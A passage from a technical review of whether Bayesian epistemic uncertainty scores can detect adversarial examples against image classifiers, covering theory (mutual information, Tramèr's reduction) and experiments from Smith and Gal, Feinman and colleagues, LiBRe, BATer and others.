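Smith and Gal tested the argument on MNIST with two kinds of images that lie between two digits. They made the first kind by blending the pixels, which produces two faint digits on top of each other. They made the second kind with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Blending the compressed versions of two digits and rebuilding the result gives a single shape partway between them, which could pass for a badly written digit.

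A dropout network's total uncertainty was high wherever the class was ambiguous, along both the autoencoder's path and the pixel path. Its epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder's path but had a clear peak along the pixel path. The same difference appeared at the midpoints of 3,000 random pairs of test digits. So epistemic uncertainty, unlike total uncertainty, separated implausible images from plausible but ambiguous ones.

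The pixel blends in this experiment are large changes that nobody optimised to mislead the network, so the result shows only that the score responds to one kind of unnatural image. Smith and Gal also mapped both scores over the autoencoder's compressed space. They found large regions, far from any training data, where total uncertainty was high and epistemic uncertainty was low, so total uncertainty would be the better warning there.

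The separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the method used to approximate the posterior. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them shapes closer and closer to a square. The results from an ensemble of ten separately trained networks roughly matched the ambiguity argument. A Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of one trained network, attributed most of the uncertainty to the epistemic part and left the aleatoric part almost unchanged. One could defend the Laplace result, since the training set had no near-squares and the shapes were therefore unfamiliar. In that case, the original argument, that ambiguous images have low epistemic uncertainty, holds only if the training data included similar images.

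*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) compared detectors on several kinds of difficult input, including images made so that people would accept more than one label. The detectors that were best at finding ambiguity did worse on adversarial inputs, and vice versa. This supports the premise that the two problems need different scores, but it doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty is the right score for detecting attacks. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites a less favourable result from Tomov and colleagues (2025). They found that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty perform close to chance when the data contain substantial ambiguity, which is where Smith and Gal expect the epistemic score to help.

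### Variance as an approximation to mutual information

Several early detectors, including one by Feinman and colleagues in 2017, measured the variance of the sampled networks' output probabilities instead of entropy or mutual information. This score is usually called softmax variance, after the final layer that produces them. To explain why this improvised score worked, Smith and Gal showed that it approximates mutual information.

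Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that network $i$ gives to class $j$, and $\bar p_j$ for the average over the $M$ networks. Using natural logarithms, epistemic uncertainty is

$$I = \sum_j \left( \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} p_{ij}\log p_{ij} \;-\; \bar p_j \log \bar p_j \right).$$

Now replace $\log p$ by the first term of its Taylor series around $p=1$, which is $p-1$. The linear terms cancel, because the average of the $p_{ij}$ is $\bar p_j$, and what remains is

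$$I \approx \sum_j \left( \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_{ij}^2 - \bar p_j^2 \right) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}_i(p_{ij}).$$

Softmax variance is this sum divided by the number of classes, so the two rank inputs identically.

The weak point is the expansion around $p=1$, since $p-1$ is a poor substitute for $\log p$ when $p$ is small. *Not Just How Much, But Where* expands the entropy around the average prediction instead and gets

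$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{\mathrm{Var}_i(p_{ij})}{\bar p_j}.$$

Here a given variance has a larger effect in a class with low average probability. The following values, calculated for two networks and two classes, show the difference. They use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

| Probability of class 1 in the two networks | Exact mutual information | Sum of variances | Variance weighted by $1/\bar p_j$ |
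|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.0201 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 1% and 3% | 0.0027 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 |
| 0% and 10% | 0.0360 | 0.0050 | 0.0263 |

All three measures agree when the average prediction is near an even split. When it is confident, the plain sum of variances is far too small and can reverse the ranking. For example, it ranks the 40%/60% input above the 0%/10% input, whereas mutual information ranks it below. Correct ranking matters most for detection in this range because successful attacks often produce confident predictions. A good or bad result for softmax variance therefore may not hold for mutual information.

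The weighted formula also becomes less accurate when a class's average probability is near zero and one network strongly disagrees with the rest, as the last row begins to show. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) similarly warns that variance in general loosely tracks mutual information when each network's predictive distribution is close to Gaussian with roughly constant variance, but diverges from it otherwise.

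### What the bound by total uncertainty proves

Smith and Gal also give the main mathematical argument against epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty cannot exceed total uncertainty, so an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident enough lowers both scores.

An attack that raises the loss can increase entropy before lowering it. With two classes, if the averaged prediction starts at 95% for the right label, the attack first moves it to 50/50, where total uncertainty peaks at 1 bit. Total uncertainty then falls as the wrong label becomes more probable, so it is still high if the attacker stops just after the label changes. The argument that raising the loss lowers entropy therefore applies to attacks like PGD, which normally keep using their perturbation budget after the label has changed.

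Even for those attacks, the bound limits only the size of the score and leaves open how attacked inputs rank against clean ones. Consider ten sampled networks and two images:

| | Predictions of the ten networks | Total | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but ambiguous | All give 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Attacked | Nine are certain of the wrong label, one of the right label | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

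The attack produced 90% average confidence in the wrong label. The attacked image has lower total uncertainty than the clean one but higher epistemic uncertainty, so only epistemic uncertainty ranks it as more suspicious. Smith and Gal reported this kind of reversal on photographs of cats and dogs, but Feng and colleagues could not replicate it after correcting errors in the code.

If each detector is set to reject 1% of clean inputs, the epistemic threshold $\tau_E$ is no higher than the total-uncertainty threshold $\tau_T$, because epistemic uncertainty never exceeds total uncertainty on any input. An attack that makes the prediction confident enough to bring total uncertainty below $\tau_E$ therefore evades both detectors. If total uncertainty ends up between $\tau_E$ and $\tau_T$, the attack evades the total-uncertainty detector but may still trigger the epistemic one. Conversely, if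 all the networks give the same low-confidence wrong prediction, total uncertainty may exceed $\tau_T$ while epistemic uncertainty is near zero. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer total uncertainty to epistemic uncertainty.

A tighter limit applies when the number of sampled networks is small. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, studied which combinations of aleatoric and total uncertainty a finite set of predictions can produce. If one of ten networks completely disagrees with the other nine, the average cannot be more confident than 90%. At 99% average confidence the disagreement must therefore be partial, and a network that hedges its prediction adds aleatoric uncertainty. For two classes, where they prove their result, the highest possible epistemic uncertainty at 99% average confidence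 works out as follows:

| Sampled networks | Total | Highest possible epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.081 bits | 0.010 bits |
| 10 | 0.081 bits | 0.034 bits |
| 20 | 0.081 bits | 0.045 bits |
| 100 | 0.081 bits | 0.081 bits |

With ten networks, aleatoric uncertainty always exceeds epistemic uncertainty once the average confidence passes about 98%. Christensen and colleagues also show that the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is too low on average when it comes from few samples. Using more samples avoids both effects. They also apply to confident clean inputs, so they compress the scores but don't determine which inputs rank higher.

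Christensen and colleagues trained networks of 4 to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, holding back three classes as unfamiliar inputs. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to around 20% for the largest, and aleatoric uncertainty often detected the unfamiliar classes better than epistemic uncertainty did. These experiments also had no attacker, but they weaken the assumption that the signal about unfamiliar inputs will be in the epistemic part.

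### A theorem about idealised Bayesian networks

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) also tried to show that the problem comes from approximate inference rather than the Bayesian approach. They prove that a Bayesian network that meets two conditions cannot have adversarial examples. They define an adversarial example as either a meaningless image that the network classifies confidently or a perturbed image that it confidently labels differently from the original. A low-confidence mistake does not count, because the network could reject it.

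The first condition concerns the architecture. The network must be unaffected by every change that leaves the true label distribution alone, such as shifting a digit sideways, and each of its sampled versions must fit the training data perfectly. Gal and Smith illustrate this with a dataset of points on two concentric spheres, one per class. If the network ignores rotations, a single training point from each sphere effectively covers the whole sphere, because every other point on it is a rotation of that one. Without this invariance, a Bayesian network could still avoid adversarial examples, but only by rejecting nearly every genuine point it had not seen.

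The second condition is that epistemic uncertainty must be greater than $h(\varepsilon)$ everywhere outside a set of balls around the points of the enlarged training set, where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a two-class prediction with probabilities $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. Within each ball, the network gives the right class a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. These balls exist because the network's output is continuous. Gal and Smith suggest $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for which $h(\varepsilon)$ is 0.47 bits. This is the epistemic uncertainty when one network in ten assigns all its probability to one class and the rest assign all of theirs to the other.

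The proof then has two cases:

1. If the perturbed input lies inside a ball, it gets the same label as the training point at the centre, so the attack has not changed the label.
2. If it lies outside every ball, then $\text{total} \ge \text{epistemic} > h(\varepsilon)$. A two-class prediction with that much entropy must have both probabilities between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, so it is not confident.

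The second case uses the same inequality as the argument against epistemic uncertainty, but in the other direction. High epistemic uncertainty implies high total uncertainty, so rejecting on total uncertainty is enough for the theorem to hold, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the epistemic score over the total one. This would change only if the data were ambiguous, and the proof assumes they are not. Gal and Smith note that one could relax this assumption by adapting the proof to use mutual information instead of entropy.

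They acknowledge that they have not proved that any such network exists. The second condition also assumes most of the conclusion, since it requires uncertainty to rise quickly enough wherever the network might go wrong. The proof assumes that the centre's label is correct throughout the ball, although the network's own confidence determines the ball's size. A ball could therefore contain images whose true class is different, unless the enlarged training set already includes them.

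Gal and Smith then asked whether a real network comes close to the ideal. They used HMC and built a version of MNIST for which they could calculate how probable each image was. An autoencoder compressed each image of a 0, 1 or 4 to two numbers. They placed a small Gaussian bump on each compressed image, summed the bumps into one distribution, and decoded 5,000 samples from it into new images.

They report three findings. Images became less probable as an attack on an ordinary network altered them, which fits the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the manifold. The HMC network's epistemic uncertainty was higher for less probable images. And a momentum-based relative of PGD had little success against HMC:

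| Perturbation limit | Network | Attack changed the label | Random noise changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% |

The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gal and Smith measured the correlation on a grid of images that were each rebuilt from two numbers, so they all lie on a two-dimensional surface. Their first finding was that adversarial images tend to leave the region where the data lie, and an attacker can leave it in hundreds of directions that the grid doesn't cover.

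The attack results have problems too. At the 0.2 limit, average total uncertainty in the HMC network was 0.59 for attacked images and 0.53 for images with random noise, so a detector would have struggled to tell an attacked image from a noisy one. The attack also computed each gradient from one freshly sampled network. Feng and colleagues point out that attacks on a randomized classifier should target the loss of the averaged prediction, and they found HMC networks highly vulnerable.

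Practical approximations more clearly fall outside the theorem. Gal and Smith found "holes" in a dropout network, regions far from the training data where its epistemic uncertainty was zero but HMC's was not. Any such hole violates the theorem's second condition. They found holes without using gradients, by searching the autoencoder's compressed space for confident predictions far from the data. In a sample of only 15 meaningless images, about three-quarters received a label with more than 90% confidence.

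Smith and Gal attribute the holes to how variational methods fit the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence heavily penalises an approximation for putting probability where the true posterior has little, but only lightly for missing regions where the posterior has a lot. The fit therefore tends to settle on one group of similar networks, which are likely to make similar predictions even where the data don't support them. Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, filled only some of the holes.

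### Whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty at all

All these arguments use mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Smith and Gal with popularising this practice. Wimmer and colleagues tested the measure against a list of properties it should have. Its best-known failure is that it is low under complete ignorance. It should also be the same for a given spread of predictions wherever they fall, but it is higher when they are near 0 or 1. For example, two networks that give a class probabilities of 1% and 3% have about 13 times the mutual information of two that give it 49% and 51%.

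That second property may be an advantage for a detector. *Not Just How Much, But Where* defends it because variance shrinks towards zero near confident predictions, however much the networks disagree. If a class has an average probability of 1%, for example, its variance can't exceed about 0.01. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds to the criticism by Wimmer and colleagues with variance-based measures, computed class by class, which treat equal spreads equally. This gives a tidier definition, but it puts less weight on small disagreements on confident inputs, where a detector has the least signal to use.

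Mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty, rises when individual predictions spread further apart around an unchanged average, and a detector of disagreement needs this property. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, so it stays the same. Because entropy is concave, the spread lowers the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the difference between the two and must rise. Wimmer and colleagues state that it can fail to rise, and later papers repeat this, but this item on the list of failures is mistaken. Their example compares two distributions with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5, so it does not test the property.

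More fundamentally, they object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty then leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, however ambiguous the data are. They conclude that the difference is at best a lower bound on true ambiguity. In three out of four cases in their experiments, the aleatoric estimate also fell as the training set grew, although the ambiguity in the data had not changed. Part of what Smith and Gal want to subtract as ambiguity may therefore be epistemic uncertainty, and removing it could make attacks harder to detect.

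Young objects that more training data need not remove epistemic uncertainty. This matters little for a detector, which only has to detect when the sampled networks' predictions differ.

Young's results on ensembles matter more. In one experiment, eight small networks trained on a problem whose true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout. Their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Young's theorem for this case covers networks that learn across many datasets, where training pushes every member towards the same correct, hedged answer. An ensemble trained once on one dataset is closer to Young's other case, linear regression with more weights than training examples. There the variance of the predictions at an input $x$ is

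$$\alpha^2 \,\|P x\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $P$ keeps only the part of $x$ that lies outside the span of the training inputs, meaning everything one can build by scaling and adding them. If one does exact Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior of scale $\tau$, the variance is the same with $\tau$ in place of $\alpha$.

This formula has a consequence for attacks that Young does not draw. Averaged over the random starts, the weights lie within the span of the training inputs. For a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length, the best way to move the average prediction is along those average weights. Such a perturbation has no part outside the span, so $Px$ stays the same, and so does the variance. The strongest attack on the prediction then leaves epistemic uncertainty exactly where it was, even under exact Bayesian inference. (With a limit on each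 pixel instead, the best perturbation usually does leave the span, and the variance may change.)

A linear regression is very different from an image classifier, but it shows that exact inference need not become uncertain when an attacker moves an input away from the data. Its uncertainty does not grow in every direction, so it fails the second condition of Gal and Smith's theorem. Better approximations to the posterior would not fix this, because the posterior is already exact.

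### Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification

Tramèr proves that rejecting adversarial examples is as hard as labelling them correctly, apart from differences in computation and a factor of two in the size of the perturbation. This result helps in judging how good any detector could plausibly be, whatever score it uses.

Start with a detector that meets Tramèr's strict standard on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$: it labels $x$ correctly, and rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of it. From this detector Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

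1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label is right, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search for an accepted image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ must succeed, because $x$ is such an image. The search may find some other image $x'$ first. But $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, which is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$, so $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and its label is also right. The classifier is therefore robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct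 half as many.

For a Bayesian detector, step 2 means searching every nearby image for one with uncertainty below the threshold. Nobody can do this exactly for a neural network, so the classifier is impractical, but Tramèr uses it to check claims about detectors. For example, a claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. At the time, the best robust classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%.

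Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance where the best classifier had 30%. The dropout-based detector of Feinman and colleagues implied at least 43%, compared with 36% for the best classifier. One MNIST detector was claimed to withstand perturbations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker within the limit could have replaced one digit with another. According to Tramèr, the main cause is that most of these detectors had been tested only against non-adaptive attacks.

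None of this proves a detector's claim false. The classifier does an enormous amount of computation for each image, and unlimited computation might make robust classification easier. Tramèr replies that the known obstacle appears to be data, since networks trained on attacked images already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training set and fall short only on new images. The construction uses the detector unchanged and needs no further training data, so a surprising detector implies an equally surprising classifier from the same data.

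The reduction also works in the other direction. Given a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input within $\epsilon/2$ of an image that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier was not robust. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness for each image, fit the predicted relation closely. One certified classifier has 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector has 37% at 8/255.

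## Tests in which the attacker ignores the detector

The early case for Bayesian detectors rests on tests with non-adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries only to change the label.

### First results on handwritten digits

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, attacked dropout networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on MNIST. They averaged 10 forward passes per prediction and compared the results with those of an ordinary network of the same shape. Minimising the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence tends to produce fits that understate uncertainty, so they trained some of the dropout networks to minimise an alternative.

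The first attack was a version of FGSM with step sizes up to 0.5. At a step size of 0.2, the ordinary network confidently mislabelled a digit that still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but their predictive entropy was high and kept rising with the step size. The second attack took 40 steps of 0.01, each raising the probability the network assigned to the digit 0. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain at the end. When one did become confident, the altered image looked so much like a real 0 that a person would also change the label, so it was hardly an adversarial example.

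Li and Gal concluded that epistemic uncertainty could identify adversarial examples, but the score they plotted was total uncertainty. (Smith and Gal later described it as the average entropy of the individual predictions, which would make it aleatoric.) Li and Gal showed how entropy changed with attack strength but gave no AUROC, so we can't tell how many clean digits a detector would have rejected. They called the results initial and asked for much more research.

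In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including a dropout network and a mean-field one, and attacked each with FGSM. They computed the gradient from the averaged prediction of 100 sampled networks, which is the appropriate target for a randomised classifier. They measured total uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and the variation ratio, which is the fraction of sampled networks whose predicted class differs from the most common one. All three scores rose well above their values on clean digits, and they also rose when the images were generated by attacking a separate, ordinary network.

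Random Gaussian noise raised the scores in much the same way. Rawat and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks treat both kinds of image as far from the training data. But a detector that rejected the noisy digits would throw away many correct predictions, because accuracy on them fell only gradually until the noise was plainly visible.

Their closest comparison of attacked and noisy digits also used a perturbation limit of 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. Any sensible classifier should be uncertain at that strength, even if it cannot detect subtler attacks.

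Results from one of the four networks also contradicted the hypothesis that uncertainty rises as inputs get farther from the data. The network's uncertainty rose sharply for attacked digits, but it was very confident about images of pure noise whose pixels had roughly the same statistics as MNIST.

### Where the attack stops

FGSM takes only one step, so it may stop near the boundary between two classes, where entropy is high for any classifier. A fairer test would let the attack continue until the network is confident in the wrong label.

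Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD started from the clean image instead of a random point nearby. One version stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. They also used two attacks that change few pixels: the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W). They scored each image by its softmax variance over 50 dropout passes. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that scored higher than their originals.

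| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopping when the label changes | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continuing | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| C&W | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The 4% figure means that the AUROC of dropout variance against that attack was at most about 0.54, and it may have been far lower. In the best case for the detector, those 4% of attacked images score above every clean image. The other 96% score no higher than their own originals, so as a group they can outrank a random clean image only about half the time. The high percentages in the table do not guarantee a high AUROC. If every score rose by a tiny amount, the table would show 100%, but the AUROC could still be close to 0.5.

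The CIFAR-10 result also tests the manifold hypothesis. Feinman and colleagues separately estimated how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. Under the continued attack, this density fell for 98.8% of the images. By that measure, the attack moved images away from the data, as the hypothesis predicts, but the dropout networks disagreed about them less rather than more. The continued attack also made much larger changes, with an average Euclidean length of 2.14, compared with 0.48 for the version that stopped early.

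Softmax variance approximates epistemic uncertainty, so a measure of disagreement can fall below its level on clean inputs even when the attacker does not try to lower it. Mutual information might have done somewhat better on such confident predictions, but Feinman and colleagues did not report it.

This work's often-cited AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST is for a logistic regression that combined dropout variance with the density estimate. The overall AUROC of that method was 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Feinman and colleagues plotted ROC curves for dropout variance alone but did not report the areas under them.

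The combined detector reached 95.4% against the continued attack on CIFAR-10, even though that attack lowered variance instead of raising it. The density estimate probably contributed most to this result. The logistic regression was also trained on attacked images, so it could have learned to treat low variance as a sign of an attack. Carlini and Wagner broke this detector with an adaptive attack later in 2017.

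### Total and epistemic uncertainty on photographs of cats and dogs

Smith and Gal were the first in this group to publish AUROCs for both total and epistemic uncertainty under the same attacks. They started with a ResNet, a standard deep image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, which they trained to tell cats from dogs. They kept the earlier layers fixed and without dropout, so the sampled networks computed the same image features and differed only in which of those features the output layer used. They averaged 20 forward passes for each prediction.

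The negatives, which the detector should accept, were a mixture of clean test images and test images with Gaussian noise. The attacks were BIM, a one-step fast gradient method (FGM) and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Smith and Gal used perturbation limits of 5 and 10, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255. They also tested the same weights with dropout turned off, which makes the model an ordinary network with no epistemic uncertainty.

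| Attack and limit | Success against dropout network | AUROC, total (dropout off) | AUROC, total (dropout on) | AUROC, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 5 | 90.0% | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| MIM, 5 | 91.7% | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| FGM, 5 | 56.3% | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| BIM, 10 | 91.7% | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| MIM, 10 | 90.7% | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 |
| FGM, 10 | 54.7% | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 |

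An AUROC of 0.071 means that a random attacked image had higher total uncertainty than a random natural one only 7% of the time, so the network was usually more certain about attacked images. Smith and Gal concluded that only epistemic uncertainty was useful, and this became the main empirical argument for preferring it.

However, an AUROC far below 0.5 is still informative. A detector that rejected the inputs with the *lowest* total uncertainty would have had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 against BIM and MIM, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for epistemic uncertainty. But this detector would reject the clean images that are easiest to classify, and it would be easy to evade. Total uncertainty peaks around the point where the label changes and then falls, so the attacker can stop when it matches that of a typical clean image. Rejecting inputs with either high or low total uncertainty would then fail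 to separate adversarial images from clean ones.

The AUROCs for epistemic uncertainty are modest. At 0.728, a random natural image is ranked as more suspicious than a random attacked one about 27% of the time. Against FGM the AUROCs were close to chance, and they fell to 0.497 and 0.491 when Smith and Gal removed the attacked images that had kept their label. Smith and Gal suspected that the poor results were connected to FGM's low success rate.

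Smith and Gal attributed the low scores of total uncertainty to the many images in the dataset that the model considers ambiguous. This can explain only part of the result, because the same weights gave 0.322 against BIM at the lower limit with dropout off and 0.071 with it on, and the photographs were equally ambiguous both times. They also noticed that turning dropout on lowered the classifier's accuracy, possibly because the dropout rate was high, and this may have made it less certain about natural images too. The noisy images among the negatives may also have widened the gap.

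The two AUROCs for BIM also mean that total uncertainty was higher for the natural image in about 93% of random pairs, and epistemic uncertainty was higher for the attacked image in about 73%. Both were therefore true in at least 65% of pairs. In those pairs, the natural image must have had more aleatoric uncertainty, which means that the individual dropout networks made less confident predictions on an ordinary photograph of a cat or dog than on an attacked one. This is possible, but surprising for a ResNet trained on such an easy task.

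The success rates also look strange. BIM changed the label for 90% of images on the dropout network but only 76% with dropout off, although Smith and Gal concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack. Doubling the perturbation limit made almost no difference. Feng and colleagues corrected the code and could not replicate the advantage that epistemic uncertainty showed in this experiment.

### Detectors that add Bayesian layers

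Later researchers still sampled networks but often changed the score. In 2021, *LiBRe*, by Deng, Yang and colleagues, converted only the last few layers of a trained network into Bayesian ones. On ImageNet, they trained 20 alternative sets of weights for the last block of a ResNet for six more passes through the data. The rest of the network runs only once per image, so prediction takes less than twice as long as with the ordinary network.

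Their score is neither entropy nor mutual information. It is the variance of the network's hidden features, before it turns them into class probabilities:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| z_t - \bar z \right\|^2,$$

where $z_t$ is the feature vector from weight set $t$ and $\bar z$ is the average over all $T$ sets. During training, Deng and colleagues also added uniform random noise to images and rewarded the network for having high feature variance on them. They acknowledge that this moves the fitted distribution slightly away from the true posterior.

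The tests used a perturbation limit of 16/255 and up to 20 attack steps. Comparing the AUROCs for different scores and networks shows where the improvement came from.

| Score | Network | FGSM | C&W | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax variance | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.759 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Softmax variance | LiBRe | 0.708 | 0.107 | 0.361 |
| Feature variance | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.607 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
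| Feature variance | Mean-field | 0.102 | 0.780 | 0.992 |
| Feature variance | Mean-field, with noise training | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.999 |
| Feature variance | LiBRe | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 |

With softmax variance, the dropout network's AUROC under PGD was 0.049. Feinman and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset. Once an attack has pushed the prediction far enough, the sampled networks' predictions vary less than they do on clean images. Deng and colleagues cited Smith and Gal's argument that softmax variance approximates mutual information as one reason to think well of the score, but they found that it did much worse than feature variance. They suggest that the final layer discards information that is irrelevant to the label but useful for detection.

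Training on noise mattered about as much as the choice of score. It raised the mean-field network's AUROC under FGSM from 0.102 to 0.986. LiBRe's near-perfect results are poor evidence that Bayesian uncertainty detects attacks without such training, because Deng and colleagues trained the network to be uncertain about small perturbations. A detector trained this way may also reject harmless noisy photographs. Deng and colleagues compared attacked images with normal ones, whereas Feinman and colleagues and Smith and Gal had also included noisy images among their negatives.

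None of the attacks in LiBRe's main experiments tried to lower the feature variance, so they ignored the detector. They did account for the classifier's randomness by targeting the prediction averaged over 20 samples.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) presents BATer, a detector that moves further from predictive uncertainty. BATer passes each input through a mean-field network several times and records the outputs of selected hidden layers. For each layer, it measures the distance between the distribution of these outputs and the distribution for training images of the predicted class. A logistic regression, trained on clean and attacked images, uses these distances to decide whether the input is adversarial.

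On CIFAR-10, BATer had an AUROC of 0.971 under PGD and detected 81.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Randomness in the weights seems to help, since the AUROC for individual CIFAR-10 classes ranged from 0.92 to 0.995 with the Bayesian network and from 0.41 to 0.73 with an ordinary one. Li, Hsieh and colleagues also offer a proof that random weights can only increase the distance between a network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version, if the network is roughly linear in its weights. But a detector does not have the original image, so it has to compare the input with other images of the predicted class, and the proof does not cover that comparison.

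In these tests the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Li, Hsieh and colleagues then designed one adaptive attack. They had noticed that hidden outputs varied more widely for PGD images than for clean ones, so they added a term to PGD that keeps the class scores close together.

| Dataset | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, adaptive | Detected at 1% false positives, PGD | Detected at 1% false positives, adaptive |
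|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.893 | 81.3% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | 0.989 | 0.945 | 73.3% | 51.9% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.976 | 0.915 | 72.9% | 22.1% |

Li, Hsieh and colleagues describe the result on CIFAR-10 as "not bad", which is fair for the AUROC. At a false positive rate of 1%, though, the detector detected almost none of the adversarial examples. The attack was also fairly weak, since it did not optimise against BATer's distances directly. The researchers considered the gradients of those distances too difficult to obtain.

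### Adversarial models are not adversarial examples

If dropout networks agree about an attacked image, the reason may be that dropout never samples the networks that would disagree. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, address this general problem. Epistemic uncertainty is an average of how far each possible network's prediction lies from the overall prediction, weighted by the network's posterior probability:

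$$I(y; w) = \int \mathrm{KL}\left[p(y \mid x, w)\,\|\,p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\right] p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

Dropout and ensembles look for networks with high posterior probability. They can miss networks that are nearly as probable but predict something very different for the input in question, and these contribute most to the integral that defines the uncertainty. QUAM searches for such networks separately for each input and uses them to improve the estimate. Schweighofer and colleagues call them adversarial models and warn readers not to confuse them with adversarial examples. The word "adversarial" in the paper's title refers to these models, and their definition involves no attacker.

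The word "adversarial" can also mislead when it describes test images. ImageNet-A, for instance, contains "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs selected because a standard classifier mislabels them. High uncertainty on those photographs would show that a score responds to naturally hard images, but not that it detects images optimised to fool the classifier.

QUAM's argument is relevant to detection because it suggests why dropout's epistemic scores might be too low on attacked images. A better estimate would help only if some plausible networks give the attacked image a different label.

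### Detectors from 2026

Recent detectors still use the language of uncertainty, but some have no distribution over weights. AEGIS, by Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, makes 10 altered copies of each image with harmless changes such as flips, blur and compression. It then computes five numbers that describe how stable the classifier's labels, features and entropy are across the copies. A small network converts these numbers into an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K = 6$ categories, namely clean images and five kinds of attack. The epistemic uncertainty is

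$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)},$$

which equals 1 when there is no evidence for any category and falls as evidence accumulates. This approach, called evidential learning, needs only one pass through the small network. Its uncertainty is a learned output and does not measure disagreement among sampled networks, so an AUROC for AEGIS says little about mutual information.

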